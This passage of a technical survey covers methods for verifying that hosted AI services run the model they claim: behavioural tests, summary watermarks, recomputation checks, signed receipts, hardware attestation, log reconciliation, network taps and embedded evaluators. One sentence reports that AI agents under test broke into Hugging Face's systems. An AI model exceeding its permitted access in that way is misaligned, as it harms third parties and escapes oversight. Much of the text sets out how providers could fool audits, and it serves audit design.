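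Collecting more data makes false accusations more likely. The tests check whether the service matches one reference configuration. An honest service in another configuration does not match it, so a large enough sample will always reveal the difference. When Lu and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour with only the default configuration, the average rate of false accusations for the open models rose from 23.7 to 37.0 per cent as they quadrupled the number of tasks.

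Some permitted changes affect behaviour more than some substitutions do, so ignoring small differences would not solve the problem either. On a standardised scale, three of the permitted configurations had median distances of 4.6 to 13.5 from the default. The median distances were 1.7 to 3.1 for three modified versions of the model: a 4-bit version, a version edited to preserve its behaviour, and one altered so that it no longer refuses requests. With a tolerance wide enough to accept every permitted configuration, the test detected none of these three versions and flagged only about a quarter of the audits of all substitutes.

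CertClaim, Lu and colleagues' method, starts with a list of configurations that the provider is allowed to use. The auditor runs the claimed model in each one on several batches of coding tasks and records how it behaves. She then gives the live service similar tasks and compares its behavior with that of each configuration separately, using the same kind of shuffling test as before.

The evidence includes how the agent alternates between inspecting, editing and testing code, how many calls it makes and how much it writes. The auditor adds some separate probes, such as KBF's questions, after calibrating them for each configuration. Suppose there are $E$ probes. For configuration $g$, she combines the evidence from the coding tasks into one p-value, $p_g^{\text{task}}$, and computes a p-value for each probe. The overall p-value for that configuration is

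$$p_g = \min\{1,\ (1+E)\,\min(p_g^{\text{task}}, p_g^{(1)}, \ldots, p_g^{(E)})\}.$$

The factor $1+E$ compensates for picking the smallest of several p-values. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if $p_g$ is at or below the chosen level, say 0.05, for every configuration on the list.

This rule limits the chance of falsely accusing an honest provider to at most 5 per cent. An honest provider is using one of the listed configurations, and the test has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting that one. The auditor accuses the provider only if the test rejects every listed configuration, which can't be more likely than rejecting the one in use. The guarantee holds for any number of tasks and however different the configurations are.

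The auditor has to combine the evidence within each configuration before she compares configurations. Suppose a compressed substitute gives these p-values with one probe:

| Permitted configuration | Coding tasks | Probe | Combined ($2 \times$ smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

The coding task results are consistent with reasoning being on, while the probe result is consistent with it being off. An auditor who checked each type of evidence separately would find an innocent explanation for each. CertClaim rejects the claim because no single configuration explains both results. In the experiments, separate checks detected a 4-bit Qwen model served in a permitted configuration in 66.7 per cent of audits, while CertClaim detected it in all of them.

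### How well CertClaim works

Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on three open and five commercial models, with 44 models in total and about 37,000 agent sessions. They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set, CertClaim averaged 0.992, while none of the six older methods exceeded 0.77. At a false-accusation rate of 1 per cent, it detected 97 per cent of substitutes.

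The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, since most were designed for plain APIs where the customer sets the configuration. A method counts as valid in the comparison unless its measured rate of false accusations is clearly above 5 per cent, so CertClaim passed in all 18 cases even though its measured rate in one was 7.1 per cent.

Its weakest results, with an AUC of 0.877, were for merged models, whose weights are a weighted average of the claimed model's and a related model's. When the related model contributed a quarter or less of the weights in a merge with Mistral's Devstral-Small-2507, a probe based on token probabilities had a detection rate of at most 8.3 per cent, however many prompts the researchers used. For a 6-bit version of Devstral, though, raising the number of prompts from 400 to 1,600 increased the rate from 8.3 to 91.7 per cent. A merge this close to the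 original may also behave almost identically for customers, though the researchers did not set out to show that.

CertClaim detected mixing fairly well. When a substitute handled half of the traffic, one batch of tasks detected it in at least 88 per cent of audits, and four batches detected it every time. When the substitute handled roughly a quarter of the traffic, one batch detected it in at least 71 per cent of audits and four batches in at least 87 per cent. The study did not report results from these tests for a substitute handling as little as 1 per cent of the traffic, and the earlier calculation suggests this would be far harder to detect.

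A provider can recognise the probes more easily than the coding tasks because the probes are single questions without the agent's usual tools. If the provider answered half of the token-probability probes with the claimed model, detection of the 4-bit version fell to 15 per cent. Substitutes that also behaved differently on coding tasks were still detected every time.

A provider may be able to recognise an audit from its tasks. Given ten past audits, a simple text classifier recognised at least 99.6 per cent of audits that used artificial tasks, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary sessions. When the tasks were real issues from the same software projects that other customers worked on, it recognised at most 1.1 per cent of audits, no better than chance. Auditors should therefore use real work from ordinary accounts. The classifier used only the wording of the tasks, but a provider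 could also use who is paying and when requests arrive to identify an audit.

The meaning of a verdict depends on the list of permitted configurations. If the list omits a system prompt that the provider legitimately uses, an honest provider may fail. If it includes a 4-bit version, CertClaim will not count that version as a substitute. Lu and colleagues compiled their lists from public documents, which can be vague about such details. They also assume that an honest provider keeps one configuration throughout the audit, so a routine update could cause a false accusation.

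For commercial models, the reference behaviour comes from the developer's own service. The method is therefore useful for checking a reseller, but it would not reveal that the developer itself had substituted a cheaper model, because that model would be on both sides of the comparison.

### Marking the reasoning summary

Some services hide a model's full reasoning and show users only a short summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put a secret mark in the summary that identifies the model. Unlike the text comparisons, this needs the provider's participation. A trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30 per cent of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries favour words from that list. The provider uses the add-on to write summaries but never sees the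 list.

To check a summary of length $T$, the auditor counts the tokens on the claimed model's list and computes

$$Z = \frac{\text{count} - \mu(T)}{\sigma(T)},$$

where $\mu(T)$ and $\sigma(T)$ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. Suppose genuine 200-token summaries contain 120 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7. A summary with only 65 would score $-7.9$, which would be strong evidence that another model wrote it.

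The researchers tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At a false-accusation rate of 1 per cent, they detected swaps between models 97.5 per cent of the time on general questions and almost always on mathematics and code. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4 per cent. Marking the summaries had little effect on answer quality.

Detection of reduced-precision models varied widely. The method detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3B in 99.9 per cent of cases on mathematics, but an 8-bit version of the smallest Qwen model in only 3.6 per cent on code. A bilingual rewrite weakened the mark, reducing average detection of swaps to 79 per cent and detection for the worst pair to 57 per cent. A substitute trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the claimed model up to 63 per cent of the time.

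Even a genuine mark does not prove that the claimed model wrote the answer. If the service produces summaries and answers separately, the claimed model could write the summary while a cheaper model writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that evidence about the answer requires either a further link between the summary and the answer or attestation.

### Repeating the computation

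A verifier who has the weights can check a particular response much more directly by running the model on it again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains why she can't rely on an exact match. In one experiment it cites, the same prompt was run 1,000 times through one large model and produced 80 different outputs because of rounding differences, even though the model always chose its highest-scoring token.

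She can keep the texts from diverging by feeding the provider's finished answer into the model instead of generating her own. The model then processes all the tokens at once, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generating them. Rounding still causes small differences at each position, but they no longer change the text that follows.

Verifiers can use activation fingerprints to check which model produced an answer. Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes for each token. In a method called TOPLOC, the provider finds the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer and sends a compressed record of their values and positions with the answer. The verifier recomputes the activations and checks that they are close enough to the provider's. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC applies a single threshold to all models and fails to detect small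 changes such as reduced precision.

Activation-DiFR compresses the activations with a random projection, which turns each long list of numbers into a much shorter one while roughly preserving the distances between lists. It distinguished 4-bit from normal precision with an AUC above 0.999 after two output tokens, and the provider had to send 25 to 75 per cent less data than with existing methods.

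However, activation fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could take an answer from elsewhere, run the attested model over it and send valid fingerprints. The fingerprints also miss errors in the final step, where the service picks a token from the model's scores. Anthropic once had such a bug, which kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts.

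Token-DiFR, from the same paper, checks the choice of tokens as well. Many services pick a token by adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total. With score $\ell_i$ for token $i$, temperature $T$ and noise $g_i$, the total is

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The noise comes from a random seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it exactly. If $\hat t$ is the token with her highest total and $t^*$ is the token the provider returned, the discrepancy is

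$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}.$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, the noise values are 0.10, 0.62 and 0.30, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.10, 2.12 and 0.50, so the verifier expects the second token. If the provider returned the first, the discrepancy is only 0.02, which rounding could explain, but if it returned the third, the discrepancy is 1.62, which would be very hard to explain by rounding. The verifier averages the discrepancies over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest runs on trusted machines.

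In tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR identified 4-bit precision with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens, and the provider did not need to compute or send anything extra. A few thousand tokens from Llama 3.1 8B were also enough to detect a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and reduced precision in the memory that stores earlier tokens. With a larger model and two types of GPU, the small temperature change became hard to detect because honest runs varied more.

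The provider must not be able to choose the seed to suit the answer, just as a prover must not be able to choose the random challenges in a cryptographic proof. Customers of open models can avoid this problem by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise. Karvonen and colleagues did this in a small study of companies serving Llama 3.1 8B.

Since the check happens after the answer, a verifier can apply it to a random sample of real traffic. Cryptographic proofs also allow this, but they take far more computation. To run the check, though, the verifier needs the weights and everything the model read, including any hidden system prompt and the user's conversation. Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so only the provider or an auditor the provider trusts could run the check.

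| Method | Access the verifier needs | Substitutes it detects | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text with one reference | Prompts, plus reference answers | Different models; many versions with reduced precision or fine-tuning | Honest changes of configuration; thin mixtures |
| Benchmark scores | Prompts, plus a reference score | Clearly weaker models | Substitutes of similar skill; recognised questions |
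| Comparing the model's scores | Public weights and the service's full scores | Reduced precision; one step of fine-tuning | Few services release the scores |
| Comparing with every permitted configuration | A list of configurations, plus reference behaviour in each | Most substitutes, including many 4-bit versions and mixtures | Merged models; recognised probes; an incomplete list |
| Marked reasoning summaries | The provider's participation and a secret key | Models of another family or size | Rewriting and imitation; answers produced separately |
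| Activation fingerprints | Weights, full context and fingerprints from the provider | 4-bit precision within a few tokens | Text from another source; faulty choice of tokens |
| Re-running with the same seed | Weights, full context and seed | Reduced precision, wrong settings and sampling faults | Variation between honest machines |

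## What operating records and on-site checks can add

An outside tester cannot see how many machines a service uses, which model each machine has loaded or how many requests the service answered last month. The provider keeps records of all this, and those records could supply the full list of responses that random checks need. But the provider writes most of the records itself, so their value depends on whether anyone else could catch a false entry.

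### Signed receipts

In AEX, the API extension that Guan proposes, a receipt contains a digest of the customer's request, a digest of the response and a signature over both. The customer chooses which parts of the request the digest covers. She can exclude fields that a gateway may legitimately add, or name fields that must stay absent so that she can detect if anyone inserts one.

Many services send an answer in pieces while the model is still generating it. Let $r$ be the digest of the request and $h_i$ the digest of the $i$-th piece together with its position. In slightly simplified form, AEX computes

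$$c_0 = H(r), \qquad c_i = H(c_{i-1}, h_i),$$

and the service signs the last value, $c_n$. As with a TEE's launch measurement, any change to the pieces or their order changes the final value. A stream that breaks off early has no final signature.

Receipts are most useful against resellers. Guan cites an audit of unofficial "shadow" APIs, which found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. Nearly 46 per cent of the endpoints it evaluated failed a model identity check. A reseller cannot forge the developer's signature, so a customer who insists on that signature would notice a substitution.

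A developer that issues receipts can still sign a cheaper model's answer, but customers keep copies of their receipts, and every copy must match an entry in any log the developer publishes. The receipts in Guan's published examples, however, have no serial numbers, so a customer cannot tell from her own receipt how many others exist.

Guan tested a prototype on a single computer with a simulated model. Checking a receipt typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, but no commercial AI service took part.

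### Records backed by hardware

Companies that run AI agents often keep signed records of what each agent did and who authorised it. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) objects that the software under suspicion writes these records itself, so they are not independent evidence. Sokolov compares them to a logbook that an aircraft's crew fills in. A flight recorder is more convincing because another company builds and seals it, and an independent investigator opens it.

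Sokolov's remedy is to have a security chip sign a report covering a digest of the agent's action, a digest that identifies the model, and a fresh nonce. In a small experiment, the verifier accepted a correct report, detected a changed model digest and a replayed report, and rejected a forged action attached to a valid report. However, the chip was emulated in software and a stand-in digest was used for the model, so the experiment shows only that the protocol can work.

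TRACE is an attempt to make such records a common standard. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of the specification, which the security company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to the project's page, PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), one signed record holds:

- a digest of the model's weights
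- the processor's measurement of the software
- a hash of the policy the agent had to follow
- a hash of its calls to outside tools, with the number of calls
- a link to an entry in a public append-only registry

Some of these fields are more trustworthy than others. The measurement comes from the processor, but the weights digest is reliable only if the measured software computes it from the files it loads. The project's example record names a closed Anthropic model. A company that uses such a model through an API has no weights to hash, so it would have to copy the digest from someone else, and the field would be only a claim. The registry also cannot show workloads that someone ran without TRACE.

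The project describes TRACE as a developer preview. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems download many software packages repeatedly, so the figure doesn't show how many services use it. It is also unclear who will lead the technical work. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later reported that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the group from their statements.

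Most hardware evidence still dates from launch. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* says continuous attestation of a running machine "remains largely undefined". A working group has published a draft framework for public comment.

### Deployment logs and scheduled tests

A deployment log lists which version of the model ran on which machine and when. A routing log lists which machine answered each request. With both, a verifier can trace any response to a model version. The provider can falsify either log, but the false entries have to be consistent with its other records. If the routing log assigns 10,000 answers to a machine that the maintenance records list as switched off, at least one of those records is wrong. The provider should publish a digest of each day's logs so that it can't remove such contradictions unnoticed after the verifier starts asking questions.

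The verifier can check the logs against regular re-evaluations of the live service. She runs the same tests every week, using the black-box methods described earlier. If scores fall sharply between 3 and 10 March, for example, and the deployment log lists no change that week, she knows to investigate those seven days. She should choose the day and hour of each test at random, because a provider that knew the schedule could serve the attested model only during tests.

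### Reconciliation

A hidden model still needs chips to run on and a cable to send its answers over, and customers usually pay for those answers. Reconciliation compares the provider's log with these other traces:

1. The provider declares its machines and network connections, and the verifier counts them on site.
2. The provider commits to the log for the period, so that it cannot adjust the totals later.
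3. The verifier adds up the tokens in the log and compares the total with the tokens billed to customers.
4. She estimates how much network traffic those tokens should have produced and compares this with the traffic that left the site.
5. She estimates how many accelerator-hours (hours of work by one GPU or similar chip) the attested model would have needed, and compares this with the hours in use.
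6. She investigates any gap too large to be measurement error.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A site has 1,000 accelerators, which provide 24,000 accelerator-hours a day. One day's log lists 80 million responses of 500 tokens each, or 40 billion tokens in total. The attested model generates 2 million tokens per accelerator-hour, so it should have needed 20,000 accelerator-hours. The provider declares the other 4,000 idle. Each token adds about 100 bytes of traffic.

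The provider also answered 4 million requests with a different model and left them off the log. These answers came to 2 billion tokens but took only 250 hours, because this model needs a quarter of the attested model's computation per token.

| Measure | Implied by the log | Actual | Gap | Standard error | Smallest gap she can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billed tokens | 40 billion | 42 billion | 5% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
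| Traffic to users | 4.0 TB | 4.2 TB | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Accelerator-hours in use | 20,000 | 20,250 | 1.25% | 3% | 9% |

The verifier raises an alarm if a measured gap exceeds two standard errors. If errors are normally distributed, an honest provider would trigger a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time. The true gap has to be three standard errors to trigger the alarm 84 per cent of the time, and the last column is calculated from that gap.

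The billing and traffic checks easily expose the hidden responses, but the accelerator check would almost certainly miss them. A gap of 9 per cent is 1,800 accelerator-hours, in which the cheaper model could generate 14.4 billion tokens, more than a third of the logged traffic. Billing and traffic are therefore the most accurate checks, but a provider can avoid the first by giving the hidden answers away free and the second by sending them over an undeclared cable.

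A longer comparison reduces only part of the error. Suppose the 3 per cent combines a random daily error of 2.2 per cent with a fixed error of 2 per cent, because the verifier has misjudged how fast the attested model runs. Over 30 days the standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.2^2}{30} + 2^2} \approx 2.04 \text{ per cent},$$

and the smallest gap she can reliably detect falls only from 9 to about 6 per cent. To do much better, she would need a more accurate benchmark of the model's speed.

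The provider could instead log every response but secretly answer some requests with the cheaper model. Tokens and traffic would match, but the accelerators would do less work than expected. If the cheaper model answered 10 per cent of requests, the site would use 1,500 fewer hours than expected, and the verifier would notice about 69 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, the shortfall would be 150 hours, far too small to detect. The provider could also hide the shortfall by running other jobs on the spare chips. Random checks are much better than reconciliation at finding substituted responses in the log, so reconciliation is mainly useful for finding responses that were never logged.

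Reconciliation of computing work has had little public testing. MIRI suggests simulating how busy the hardware should be and comparing the result with its actual output, but refers to other groups' unpublished work for the details.

### Network taps

In MIRI's draft design, the verifier does not need to take the provider's word for the list of responses, because devices on the network cables produce a record of everything that crosses them. The design assumes that neither side trusts the other's chips, and works as follows:

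1. A tap on the cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world copies all the traffic and hashes it in small batches. It cannot tell an answer from any other data.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier over optical fibre. A splitter sends the provider an identical copy, so it can confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else.
3. The provider stores the original traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which response.
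4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
5. The provider enters the matching data into a sealed-off computer system in its own building. This contains at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes and reruns the model.
6. If the machines agree, a very short verdict leaves the building. The prompts, answers and weights stay inside.

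A provider that ran a hidden model behind the tap would have to account for its traffic. It could leave the answers out of the manifest or mislabel them, but a random check of those hashes would expose either. The provider fails the check if data is missing or doesn't match its hash. A rerun that gives a different output leads to an investigation, since the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the machines disagree, no verdict is released from the site.

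The rerun has to reproduce the original output exactly, despite rounding differences, so the provider records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. MIRI's draft cites a working emulator for this, but describes it as a proof of concept not yet optimised for speed.

An optional addition tests whether a server has room for a second model. The verifier fills the free memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. A server holding another model in that memory would have to fetch the data from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while a request to another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. According to the draft, there is no known demonstration that a probe on the network can measure this difference. Filling the working memory of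 a group of servers would also take them out of service for tens of minutes.

All of this depends on physical security. The verifier has to monitor who enters the data centre, inspect the cabling, and make sure the servers can't communicate in other ways, such as by radio or through the power lines. MIRI thinks such hidden channels can realistically be limited to less than a few kilobits per second, but not eliminated. One kilobit per second carries about 30 tokens of plain text per second, which is enough for a conversation but far too little for a large commercial service.

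Much of the design is untested. Nobody has yet built a fixed-circuit version of the device that strips hidden messages from the traffic, and the mix of traffic in and out of AI data centres is not well known. MIRI also describes its analysis of possible attacks as underdeveloped. It aims to keep the cost below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 per cent, but this is not an estimate. The taps also reveal nothing about a data centre that the provider never declared.

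### Evaluators inside the company

An outside researcher with a desk, a company laptop and the right to question staff could check much of this without new hardware. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such "embedded evaluators". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to do the same and to give the evaluators employee-level access.

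Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information, which would at least let readers know that something is missing.

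METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, has a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

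OpenAI first published its own principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Depending on the task, they may see unreleased models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

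Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. (OpenAI's rules include a section on "attestation", which seems to mean that the company confirms in a statement what an assessor has heard informally. It has nothing to do with certificates.)

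Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and said it dismissed all three for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

Access is of limited use if investigators don't have enough time to review the material. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly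 worse than a human researcher's.

To check the whole-deployment claim, an evaluator with an employee's access could pick live machines at random, hash the weights they have loaded and read the routing rules. To check the no-selection claim, she could compare the published results with the company's internal list of test runs and ask staff about any that were left out. None of the tasks that ITPro lists for OpenAI's assessors includes checking that the served model is the tested one. Transluce comes closest to checking for selection, since it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, but a gap in testing is different from a withheld result. METR's lack of access to customer data at Anthropic would probably prevent it from rerunning customers' requests, but not from comparing digests.

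### Combining the evidence

Suppose a regulator starts with a 10 per cent probability that a provider substitutes at least 1 per cent of its responses. She makes 299 random checks and all of them pass. By the earlier formula, a provider that substitutes that much would pass them all with probability at most $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$. If she treats every other provider as certain to pass, the probability falls to at most

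$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.0495}{0.10 \times 0.0495 + 0.90} \approx 0.0055,$$

or about 0.55 per cent. If the provider can recognise the checks, the probability stays at 10 per cent.

She may not know which of these is true. If there is a one in four chance that a cheating provider can recognise the checks, the result is about 3.1 per cent. Even an unlimited number of checks would not bring it below 2.7 per cent, so making the checks harder to recognise would help her more than adding more of them.

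Combining kinds of evidence helps most when each rules out a different way of cheating. Suppose the initial 10 per cent consists of 6 per cent for substitutes on the provider's list of responses and 4 per cent for substitutes missing from it. Random checks can find only those on the list. Assume that reconciliation finds only the missing ones, does so four times out of five, and never flags an honest provider.

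| Clean results from | Remaining probability of substitution |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| 299 random checks | 4.6% |
| Reconciliation | 7.0% |
| Both | 1.2% |

She must not count the same evidence twice. Suppose a clean routing log is five times as likely from an honest provider as from a cheating one. It lowers her 10 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. The provider then sends her a dashboard and a quarterly report, both calculated from the same log. If she treated these as two further pieces of evidence of equal strength, she would arrive at about 0.09 per cent. In general,

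$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{cheating}) = P(E_1 \mid \text{cheating}) \times P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{cheating}),$$

and the same holds for an honest provider. Once she has the log, $E_1$, a report calculated from it, $E_2$, is certain to agree, so the last factor is 1 in both cases and the report tells her nothing new.

Overlap between two pieces of evidence is often harder to see. A billing total may come from the same database as the routing log, so one false entry changes both. Before the regulator treats two pieces of evidence as independent, she should ask whether a single false entry, stolen key or faulty meter could have made both look clean. Invoices she collects from customers would count separately, because the provider cannot change them after sending them.
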